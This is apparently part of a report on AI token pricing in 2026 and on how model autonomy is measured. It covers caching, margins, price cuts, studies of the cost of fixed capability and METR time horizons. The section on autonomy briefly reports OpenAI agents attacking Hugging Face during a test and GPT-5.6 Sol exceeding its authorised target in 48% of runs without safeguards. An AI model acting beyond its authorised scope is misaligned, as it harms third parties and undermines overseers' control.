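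### Why the price is not the cost

A comparison of price and cost has to account for cached text, which makes up most of a long job. Suppose 95% of a job's tokens are cached input, 4% are new input and 1% are output. These shares are invented but plausible for a coding agent, a model that works through many steps with tools. At Fable 5.2's rates, ignoring the storage charge, the customer would pay an average of 91 cents per million tokens. If reading cached text cost the provider nothing, serving the hypothetical model above would cost about 16 cents per million tokens. The provider's gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of serving, would then be about 83%.

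Outside estimates for Anthropic are similar. The research firm SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's gross margin on inference at over 70% in April 2026, and on sales through its API (application programming interface), the service businesses use to buy tokens, at over 85% in July. These estimates are probably based in part on how much computing capacity Anthropic has available.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough check. Its compute bill was 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 34% of that bill went on serving customers, so serving took no more than about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue. That figure covers subscriptions as well as API sales, and it leaves out support staff and payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude. Still, all three figures suggest that the price is several times the cost of the chip time. The difference helps pay for training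 and research.

With a margin of 85%, a developer could cut its price by a factor of 6.7 before selling at a loss, even if its costs stayed the same. It could also absorb a large rise in the cost of chips.

Launch discounts are another reason a list price can mislead. Google sold Gemini 4 Carbon and the more economical Argon at $2/$10 until the end of November, with the price set to double on 1 December. Carbon's full price is within the strict tolerance around today's $40, but its introductory price was well outside it. Google has also scheduled the prices of two of its cheaper Gemini Flash models to double on 1 January 2027, according to Franzen, so some prices will rise in 2027 whatever happens to costs. But developers don't always end a discount when they said they would. Anthropic introduced Claude Sonnet 5 at a temporary $2/$10 in June and made the price permanent in August.

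Subscribers pay a monthly fee for a usage allowance, so they have no listed price per token. Exame (2026) notes that November's cut to Astra's price did not apply to ChatGPT subscriptions. For subscribers, developers can change the allowance instead. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic marked the Fable launch by resetting subscribers' usage limits up to three times, and that Pro subscribers can use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable.

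### The price cuts of July to November 2026

*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists most of the cuts. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. On 21 August it cut GPT-5.6 Sol from $5/$30 to $4/$20 for three months. On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same input and output prices as Fable 5 but a 75% lower price for cached input. On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna at half the reduced prices or less, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 at 20% less than Opus 5. A week later OpenAI halved the cached price for Sol. In November both companies cut their flagship prices by 20%.

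List prices for input and output understate these cuts. The table below compares the fall in the output price with the fall in the average price per token for the job described above, with 95% cached input.

| Models compared | Period in 2026 | Fall in output price | Average per million tokens | Fall in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | June to November | 20% | $1.85 to $0.91 | 51% |
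| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | September to November | 20% | $1.85 to $1.10 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | July to September | 20% | $0.93 to $0.55 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol | June to November | 67% | $0.98 to $0.28 | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna | June to September | 92% | $0.20 to $0.02 | 91% |

The price of using Anthropic's best model for a long job halved in five months, mainly because cached text became cheaper. Woolf estimates that the September cut alone saved 70% to 75% on coding, reasoning that cached text accounts for 96% to 99% of spending. But that range looks more like cached text's share of tokens. An output token from Fable 5 cost 50 times as much as a cached one, so output would account for about a third of the bill even if it made up only 1% of tokens. A lower price per token also doesn't guarantee a cheaper job. Tests by Artificial Analysis, quoted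 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic ने लॉन्च किए Claude Fable 5.2 और Mythos 5.2* (2026), found that Fable 5.2 cost about twice as much per task as Fable 5.1 at maximum effort.

The developers say serving has become cheaper. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI credited its September prices to improvements in caching and inference, and a spokesperson told Franzen that the new prices were permanent. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 needs less computing to serve than Opus 5. This explanation fits both the steep fall in cached prices and the new models, which may well be smaller or better designed than the old ones.

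That explanation doesn't fit the July cut to Luna nearly as well. OpenAI had launched the model less than five weeks earlier, and the cost of serving it is unlikely to have fallen fivefold in that time. Woolf points to competition. Customers can often switch models by changing a single setting, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had been selling a small model for $0.14/$0.28 since April. A chart that OpenAI published with the cut suggests that, at the old price, Luna would have been worse value than another DeepSeek model. OpenAI had made a cut of the same size in June 2025, when it lowered the price of its o3 model by 80%, to $2/$8. Until then, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had been much cheaper at similar performance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today*.

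Competition between the two American companies probably explains the timing of the flagship price cuts. Anthropic's cut on 9 November made Fable cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI matched the new price to the dollar eight days later. The much larger cuts in the lower tiers suggest that prices fall furthest where buyers have the most alternatives.

The difference between the two explanations matters for 2027 because savings from cheaper serving can continue for as long as engineers keep finding them, while a cut that comes out of the developer's margin is limited, and the developer can reverse it.

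### What businesses have been paying

American companies on Ramp's platform paid an effective price of 68 cents per million tokens in September, down 41% from March. The effective price reflects discounts, caching and the companies' choice of model. The September figure predates the price cuts of 22 September and November.

In *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, attributes the fall to both price cuts and customers switching to cheaper models. Kharazian says companies are setting defaults that steer staff towards mid-tier models. But switching out of the frontier tier can't account for most of the fall in August. OpenAI's effective price fell 38% from the start of the month, to 48 cents, and Anthropic's fell 22%, to 90 cents. If usage is measured in tokens, the drop in the frontier tier's share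 of usage from 53% to 45% would lower the average price by only 15%, even if every other model were free. Most of the fall must have come from lower prices, more caching or switching between models in the same tier.

The top 1% of spenders provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. They cut their spending by nearly 10% in August, to about $7,200 per employee a month, though one month's data can't show whether the decline will last. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, had said that an engineer on $500,000 a year should use $250,000 worth of tokens, or nearly $21,000 a month. The top spenders use about a third of that per employee.

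Anthropic has charged nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI all year, and its effective price has stayed at or above about 90 cents since June. Kharazian takes this as a sign of some pricing power, though he thinks the advantage is shrinking. Effective prices jumped when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and when OpenAI launched Sol, then fell back both times. He thinks businesses are willing to pay high prices, but they compare the expensive models with mid-tier ones that are also very good. Open-source and Chinese models don't seem to be taking many of these customers directly, since only 3.6% of businesses on the platform use them.

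Woolf reports a similar fall at Vercel, a company that routes developers' requests to different models. By October, the cost per token there had dropped to 43% of its April level, while total spending rose.

### What could move prices in 2027

Better chips should lower the cost of serving models. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that work through many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power could therefore serve about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. The index behind the first figure, described in *Our latest work*, also counts memory and communication between chips, which limit the speed of output.

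If that gain continues and chips keep delivering 1.49 times as much computing per dollar each year, the cost of serving the same model will fall by a factor of about 2.6 by the end of 2027. This assumes that the chips responsible for the first gain cost no more per unit of computing power, which may be too optimistic. But even if developers passed on the whole saving, today's $40 would fall only to about $15, which is within the strict tolerance.

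Developers could instead spend the saving on a bigger model. A flagship that needed 2.6 times as much chip time per token could sell at today's price with the same margin. The forecast is that developers will do something like this. Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced more expensive tiers in 2026 while their older tiers got cheaper, which supports the forecast at the top of the market.

Supply is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. A shortage would normally raise prices, yet in November Anthropic lowered the price of its best model even though, according to its prospectus, demand exceeded its compute. Competition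 for customers, or a fall in the cost of serving, must have outweighed the shortage.

A shortage of the fast memory attached to AI chips would hurt serving in particular, because memory limits both the speed of output and the number of jobs that can share a rack. Electricity is only a small part of the cost of running AI chips, so higher electricity prices would hardly affect the price of a token. But new chips can't run until a data centre has power for them, and a delay in getting that power makes the chips already in service more expensive to rent.

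Developers could absorb much of this. In the example with 95% cached input, doubling the rental price of chips would raise the cost of serving from 16 cents to about 31 cents per million tokens. At a price of 91 cents, the margin would fall from 83% to about 66%. A developer might still raise its price to ration scarce capacity or to keep the margin it needs to pay for training. DeepSeek already charges twice as much at peak hours as at other times.

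Two forecasts that Gartner published on 25 March 2026 seem to contradict each other but could both be right, because one concerns what providers pay and the other what customers pay. Gartner (2026) predicts that providers' costs will fall by over 90% by 2030 because of better chips, better model design and fuller use of hardware. It also expects that providers will not pass on all of their savings, and that total inference costs will rise because use will grow faster than token costs fall. In *Analyst Take*, Scheibmeir and Swan (2026) argue that the cost of using advanced AI is at an all-time low that will not last, because of hardware constraints, energy demands and market consolidation.

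Neither forecast is specific enough to predict a list price for 2027. The warning about rising prices has so far been wrong for the average customer, since Ramp's effective price peaked in the month Gartner published the warning and then fell by two-fifths. It has been more accurate for customers who always buy the best model. In March, Anthropic's best generally available model was Opus 4.6, at $25 per million output tokens, and Fable 5.2 now costs $40.

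## The price of a fixed capability, and the capability a fixed price buys

OpenAI's best model costs only a third less per output token than GPT-4 did in 2023, but a customer now gets far better work from each token. One way to measure the improvement is to fix a score on a standard test, or benchmark, and track how fast the price of reaching it falls. The other is to fix the price and track how fast the best score it buys rises.

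Measuring how much capability a fixed price buys is closer to the forecast, which is that frontier models will cost about the same but be more autonomous. Most research instead measures how the price of reaching a fixed score falls, partly because price drops are easier to compare. A tenfold price drop means the same thing on every test, while a ten-point gain is usually much harder to achieve at 85% than at 45%.

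If we know how much extra spending raises a score, we can convert a fall in the price of a fixed score into a gain in the score that a fixed price buys. When the price of a score falls by a factor of *g* in a year, a buyer who spends the same as before gets the score that used to cost *g* times as much. In Amodei's hypothetical case, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points, so a thirteenfold yearly fall in price would add about 22 points a year at the same spending, and a 40% fall would add only about 4. Studies published this autumn have estimated both rates of decline.

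### What the cheapest good-enough model costs

The simplest way to measure the price of a fixed capability is to pick a test and a pass mark, then find the cheapest model that reaches the mark at each date. The venture capital firm a16z did this in 2024 with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that prices fell about tenfold a year. No model could score 83 before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and by late 2024 the price of that score had fallen by a factor of about 62. Epoch AI did a similar study in 2025 with prices from April 2023 to March 2025. Its estimates of the price decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the threshold, according to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026).

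Both studies used the price per token, which overstates the saving when newer models use more tokens. Reasoning models use more because they write out their working at length before they answer.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore priced whole tests. They took the number of tokens each model used on a test from Epoch AI's records and multiplied it by the lowest price on sale at the time, which they mostly recovered from archived web pages. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover three tests. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, OTIS Mock AIME consists of competition mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real faults in software. For each test they fitted the equation

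log(cost of the test) = *a* + *b* × logit(score) + *c* × time

The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where points are harder to gain. The coefficient *c* gives the change in cost over time for models with the same score. The main estimates include a model only if no earlier model had scored higher for less money.

| Test | Yearly fall in cost, good-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
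|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a price fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is very weak. It rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes a price rise. This matters for the forecast because fixing software is the closest of the three to the work that autonomous models do.

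They also used open-weight models to estimate how much of the fall came from better algorithms. Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Among these models, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on the mathematics test. Chips of a given performance got about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.43. Dividing that out leaves a factor of a little over 3 a year for everything else, including better model designs, better training data and small models trained on the answers of large ones.

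On the mathematics test, costs fell 2.5 times as fast when the sample included closed models. Gundlach and colleagues interpret a difference of this kind as a squeeze on closed developers' profit margins. On GPQA Diamond the difference was only about 1.2 times, and the intervals overlap on both tests, so these estimates only roughly separate the effects of competition and technology. Still, perhaps a third of the logarithmic fall on one test could have come from lower margins, which developers can't keep cutting indefinitely.

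### The thirteenfold estimate

*The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI by Roodman and Luke Emberson (2026), estimates that the price of a given score has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of about 13 a year. The estimate covers five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. It avoids the problem with token prices because it measures the cost of answering a test question. For each score, Roodman and Emberson looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit.

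*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that prices fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year on the games and 16 to 19 a year on mathematics. They fell fastest when a score was new, by 66% a quarter, or a factor of 75 a year. Two years later they were falling by 32% a quarter, or a factor of 4.7 a year. Gundlach and colleagues found something similar on GPQA Diamond, where the cost of the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year and the cost of the lowest band fell by a factor of 1.7.

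One possible reason is that a developer can charge a premium while its model is the only one that can do something, but loses it when competitors catch up. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that in that case the early price falls are partly a return to normal margins, and the cost of producing the answers falls more slowly than the price. The article also notes that the slowdown with age is pronounced on only three of the five tests.

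The price fall in Roodman and Bye's leading example is much steeper than their average. They estimate that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond at $0.30 a question and that, less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. They date o3 to 31 January 2025, but OpenAI did not release it until April, so either the model or the date must be wrong. Part of the fall probably came from a single price cut, because the period ends in late July 2026, when OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. Without that cut, the fall would have been about 145-fold.

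Another objection is that investors might be subsidizing the low prices. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, suggested that the curve would be much flatter if it included AI companies' losses. Those losses seem to come mainly from training and research, since outside estimates put Anthropic's gross margin on inference at over 70%. But the price of an older capability usually depends on small, cheap models, which have no comparable margin estimates.

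### Two examples of very large price falls

ARC-AGI-1 tests whether a model can work out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. In December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run o3 on it at a high reasoning setting, according to Gundlach and colleagues. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% for $0.52 a task, a result verified by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test. The cost per task had fallen by a factor of nearly 5,800. Gemini's score was at most two points below o3's, so a lower score can't explain much of the difference.

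The $3,000 was a poor starting price, though, because OpenAI chose to spend it on a record attempt, and nobody was selling ARC-AGI answers at that rate. A developer chasing a record will often pay an enormous amount for the last few points, so an index that starts from a record attempt will show an enormous fall as soon as anyone solves the same puzzles economically. The example shows how quickly an extravagant method can become affordable, but not how fast prices fall each year for ordinary work.

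In a more typical example, OpenAI reports that its cheaper November model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored close to its September flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on the coding test FrontierCode at about a fifth of the cost. The saving matches the difference in list prices, so the two models probably used similar numbers of tokens.

These figures come from the seller and cover only one test, and a cheaper model that matches a flagship on coding may do worse on other work. But the pattern is common. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) had reported in September that mid-tier models offered 90% of flagship capability at a sixth of the cost.

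The forecast is about the price of frontier models, which can fall much less than the price of a fixed capability, as the Sol example also shows. A customer who was happy with GPT-6 Astra's coding in September could switch to Sol and pay a fifth as much per token. A customer who always wants OpenAI's best model would have moved to GPT-6.2 Astra and paid 80% of the September price.

### Prices across the whole market

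A threshold study tracks the cheapest model that meets the threshold at each date. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how prices changed across the whole range of models on sale, which is closer to how a national statistics office tracks consumer prices.

Statistics offices often use a matched-model index, which compares each product's price with its price a month earlier. Suppose an AI model costs $10 all year, and in July a competitor releases one that is twice as capable for the same price. The index shows no price drop because neither model's price changed, even though $10 now buys a much better model.

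A hedonic index tries to correct for this by estimating how much of a product's price reflects its quality. Zhu's version uses the equation

log(price) = *α* + *β* × capability + *δ* + error

where *β* measures how much more a more capable model usually costs, and *δ* is a separate number for each month. A fall in *δ* between two months means that models of equal capability got cheaper. Zhu re-estimates the equation over a moving window of 13 months, because the extra price that capability commands has itself been falling.

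The measure of capability comes from 4,605 scores by 782 AI models on 64 tests. Zhu's statistical model treats each score as the result of the AI model's ability and the test's difficulty, so that AI models that took different tests can be compared. Ten tests taken by both older and newer models, which Zhu calls anchors, put them on the same scale. The prices are list prices per token, weighted three parts input to one part output.

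From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell 7% a year. The hedonic index fell 0.51 a year in natural logarithms, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price of the models on sale rose 0.07 a year in logs, but the gain in average capability was worth a price fall of 0.58 a year, so the whole quality-adjusted fall came from better models. On average, developers used their efficiency gains to improve models rather than lower prices, roughly as forecast.

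The fall came in a few steps, with half of it in February and September 2025. Those drops came with new models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in February and the two smallest versions of GPT-5 in September. From January to July 2026, the index's central estimate rose 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28, which is consistent with anything from a 17% fall to a rise of about a third.

That flat stretch is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it looks. Zhu's data ended just as the price cuts of July to November 2026 began, and his prices leave out caching and discounts. Effective prices on Ramp's platform, which reflect both, fell steeply between March and September.

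The first version of Zhu's paper included August 2026 and reported that prices fell by 0.73 a year in logs. Zhu later dropped that month because its prices came from a different kind of source, which changed the mix of models. Among the 203 models with a price in both July and August, the median price change was zero. The November version, which reports a fall of 0.51, replaces the earlier result.

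Zhu has withdrawn the first version's finding about the price per completed task. To estimate that price, he multiplies each model's token price by the number of output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. But the testing company Artificial Analysis measured those tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply the same count to every earlier month. His three ways of constructing the index give estimates from a fall of 0.48 a year to a rise of 0.79, and every interval includes zero. His data therefore don't establish that the price per task fell, though they don't rule out a large fall.

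Zhu's per-task prices also cover too few models to test Epoch's thirteenfold estimate. Emberson and Roodman found 87 models that were, at some point during the months Zhu's series covers, the cheapest way to reach a given score. Zhu has per-task prices for only 14 of them.

### When models have seen the test

All these studies depend on test scores meaning the same thing for old and new models. Developers collect training text from the internet, where test questions and answers circulate, so a newer model may have been trained on a test that an older one was not, a problem called contamination. A cheap new model can then match an expensive old one on the test without matching it on fresh problems, and the price of a fixed capability will seem to fall faster than it does. a16z warned about this in 2024 and noted that developers could also train on MMLU deliberately.

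Emberson and Roodman call the deliberate practice "benchmark-maxxing". Hindustan Times reports that they don't think it can explain the whole fall in price, though it is hard to say how much it does explain. It can particularly distort threshold studies, because they use the lowest price among all models that pass. A single small model that does unusually well on one test can set the price for that score, even if no other model's result is inflated.

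Zhu measured how much a price index depends on suspect tests. For each anchor test, he checked whether models released in different years scored differently from what their overall ability would predict. Six of the nine anchors he could check failed. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between older and newer models, so a failed check doesn't prove that a test leaked.

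He then recalculated the index without those six tests. The ranking of models barely changed (its correlation with the old ranking was 0.998), but the price fall became considerably smaller under two of his three methods for handling errors in the capability estimates.

| Method for handling errors in capability | Yearly price fall, all ten anchors | Yearly price fall, six anchors removed |
|---|---|---|
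| Random draws from the range of plausible capabilities (Zhu's main method) | 40% | 29% |
| Estimates adjusted for their likely error | 53% | 30% |
| Estimates taken at face value | 59% | 32% |

The change is too uncertain to distinguish from zero under Zhu's main method, but it is clear under the other two. A hedonic index depends on the size of the capability gaps between models as well as their order. When Zhu removes the suspect tests, a given gain in capability corresponds to a much smaller difference in price, so the same improvement in models counts as a smaller saving.

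Two sets of tests can rank hundreds of models almost identically and still imply that prices fall at different rates, 32% a year on one set and 59% on the other, so agreement between leaderboards doesn't make a price index reliable.

### Why the estimates range from 40% a year to thirteen times

After a 40% price cut, a buyer pays 60 cents for what used to cost a dollar, a reduction by a factor of about 1.7. The comparison below also gives each study's result as a factor.

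| Study | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | Tokens from the cheapest model at a set score | 2021 to 2024 | About 10 times |
| Epoch AI (2025 study) | Tokens from the cheapest model at a set score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole test, for good-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman | A test question, by the cheapest route to a set score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 times |
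| Zhu | Tokens from all listed models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |

At least one estimate falls outside those limits. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post on a consultancy's blog, puts the fall at about 30-fold in a year, based on Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task.

The most obvious difference is that Zhu covers the whole market while Roodman tracks the cheapest option. Zhu's index counts a model for as long as its price stays listed, even if it is no longer worth buying. When Gundlach and colleagues included such models, their estimates fell by 29% on GPQA Diamond and 40% on mathematics.

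But this can't be the main explanation. In Zhu's own data, the lowest price for a model with above-median capability by January 2025 standards fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year. For a model in the top quarter by the same standards, it fell by a factor of 2.3, which is still far below 13.

The choice of models seems to matter more. Zhu's index gives rarely used models as much weight as popular ones. He had usage data for 56 models sold on the marketplace OpenRouter during 2025, and their quality-adjusted price fell by a factor of about 7 over the year. When he weighted the models by the number of tokens customers used, it fell by a factor of about 22. The sample is small and covers a single year, and the calculation uses a simpler form of the index, but the result suggests that prices fell much faster for the models people use most than for the average listing.

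The estimates also depend on the period they cover. Roodman's data go back to 2023, when GPT-4 had few rivals and its price had a long way to fall. Zhu's data cover only the eighteen months before August 2026 and include seven months with no decline. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that Epoch's curve for the years before 2023 is an extrapolation, so the claim that the trend has lasted five years is less well supported than the measured part of the trend.

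The age of the scores may explain some of the rest. Several models could already reach Zhu's two thresholds in January 2025, and older capabilities get cheaper more slowly in both Roodman's results and those of Gundlach and colleagues. New capabilities tend to get cheaper very quickly, which raises the average rate of price decline in any study that keeps adding them.

It is less clear whether counting tasks instead of tokens raises or lowers the estimates. Gundlach and colleagues think it lowered theirs, because newer models use more tokens per answer. Emberson and Roodman also count the tokens in each answer, but they let the buyer choose the cheapest reasoning setting that reaches the score, which should raise their estimates. A customer with a fixed kind of problem could do the same if they knew in advance which setting would be enough.

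For such a customer, a price fall by a factor of 5 to 13 a year is probably the better guide. At that rate, a question that costs $20 today would cost between $1.50 and $4 in December 2027, compared with $12 at Zhu's rate. All of these figures come from list prices, and mostly from short, self-contained questions. A commenter called Mira on Roodman and Bye's summary expects the cost of open-ended work to fall much more slowly, because it includes failed attempts, software that checks the results and a person who signs them off. That seems right, since the price of a person's time is not falling nearly as fast.

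### What a fixed price buys

If the price of a given score falls so fast, the best score at a given price should rise quickly. Of these researchers, only Gundlach and colleagues measured this directly. They also found that the cost of getting the best available score has risen.

The cost of running the best-performing model on the three tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The price per token fell, but developers set new records with larger models and much longer reasoning. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price per token falls to a tenth while an extra point of performance takes a hundred times as much computing, so the record costs ten times as much as before.

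These figures can go into the *r*/*g* formula from the argument for the forecast, where *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency and *r* is how much more the added capability would have cost without that gain. If *g* was between 5 and 10, a 3- to 18-fold rise in cost implies that *r* was between 15 and 180. To meet the strict tolerance, *r* would have had to stay below 16 if *g* was 5, or below 32 if *g* was 10. So over most of that range, the cost of frontier models rose by more in 2024 and 2025 than the strict tolerance allows for 2027.

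Part of that rise may have been a one-off. The data cover the months when developers moved from models that answered at once to models that reasoned at length. Developers can't repeat that switch, although they can keep making the reasoning longer. Costs per task have kept rising since. Artificial Analysis measured $3.14 a task for Claude Fable 5 and $3.69 for Fable 5.1, as Tom's Hardware reports, and later found that Fable 5.2 cost about twice as much as 5.1 at maximum effort. If the three figures are comparable, the cost per task rose from $3.14 to more than $7 between June and November 2026, while the list price fell by 20%. At that pace, the cost per task would pass the strict limit in about seven months.

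About half of the progress that good-value models made on GPQA Diamond went along with higher spending, and the rest came without it. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores rose over time, then repeated the estimate for models with the same running cost. The good-value models improved by 1.30 logits a year in the first estimate and by 0.68 in the second.

The effect was smaller on the other two tests. The table converts the estimates into percentages for a model that scores 50% at the start of the year. It compares the trend among record-setting models, whatever they cost to run, with the trend among good-value models at constant cost.

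| Test | Score after a year at the frontier | Score after a year at constant cost | Pace at constant cost, relative to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 66% | 68% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 71% | 89% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 92% | 90% | 88% |

On software and mathematics, a buyer with a fixed budget got nearly all of the year's improvement. On the mathematics test, a ten-cent model could match what a one-dollar model had done only about three months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be the reason, because it can improve a model at these tasks without directly making it more expensive to run. In software, the average cost of a test run also stayed roughly level across all the models they studied, although it reached thousands of dollars for some.

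This is the most direct support for the forecast in any of the price studies, but the frontier trends rest on only seven models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other tests. When Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for cost among the seven record-setting models alone, the GPQA Diamond trend did not change, so the finding that spending explains half the progress depends on the wider sample. The adjustment can't show cause and effect either. A more expensive model is often better for other reasons, such as newer training data, so some of the improvement that the regression attributes to price has other causes.

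Contamination affects this measure too. If newer models' training data includes more of a test, their scores at a constant price will rise even when their ability doesn't.

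## How autonomy is measured and how fast it has grown

The tests in the price studies are mostly short questions, so a rising score doesn't show that a model can work alone for longer. People use "autonomy" to mean the length of task a model can complete, how reliably it does so, or how much freedom its developer or user allows it.

Suppose a model can finish a day's work about half the time, but a firm approves it only for jobs that would take a person an hour. If the firm raises the limit to a day, the same model will do much longer work unsupervised, which a forecast about the models of 2027 shouldn't count as progress. The one-hour limit could still be sensible. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completes about half of tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, but it reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 70 minutes. A firm that needs four jobs in five done properly would limit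 it to roughly an hour's work.

How much a model is allowed to do also depends on whether it stays within its instructions. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, and OpenAI then built an evaluation of how models behave when a task is very hard or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A firm could reasonably give Astra more freedom even if both models could finish equally long tasks.

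The forecast is about the length of task, which means little without a stated success rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

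1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.
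3. The model attempts each task six times, using tools, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve has the form

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* that makes the right-hand side zero, and the 80% horizon is the value that makes it ln 4, or about 1.39. The coefficient *b* measures how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer.

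For Opus 4.6, a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes imply that *b* is about 0.41. The curve then predicts 81% success on a one-hour task and 33% on a 40-hour task. The 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and the results would be sensitive to any faulty ones.

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is the time a task takes people, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a single task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only some of the failures.

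METR's human times are how long tasks take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knows the code could be much faster, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that employee does in a day.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | |
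| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours | About 4 hours |

The first three figures come from METR (2026), which re-estimated its series in January on a larger set of tasks. A correction in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The next three pairs come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October. The 80% figure for Mythos Preview comes from a chart in Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November.

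The 50% horizon grew twelvefold in the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so a growth rate based on these two models is very rough.

The 50% horizon doubled between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The newer model may have completed more long tasks without becoming more reliable on short ones. The method could also have produced the difference. METR (2026) explains that the curve used to estimate both horizons has only two parameters and can't fit its top and bottom separately, so better results on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

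### What the doubling times imply for a year

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR's series since 2019 | 3.6 times |
| 131 days | METR's models since 2023 | 7 times |
| About 4 months | Several readings from 2026 | 8 times |
| 89 days | METR's models since 2024 | 17 times |

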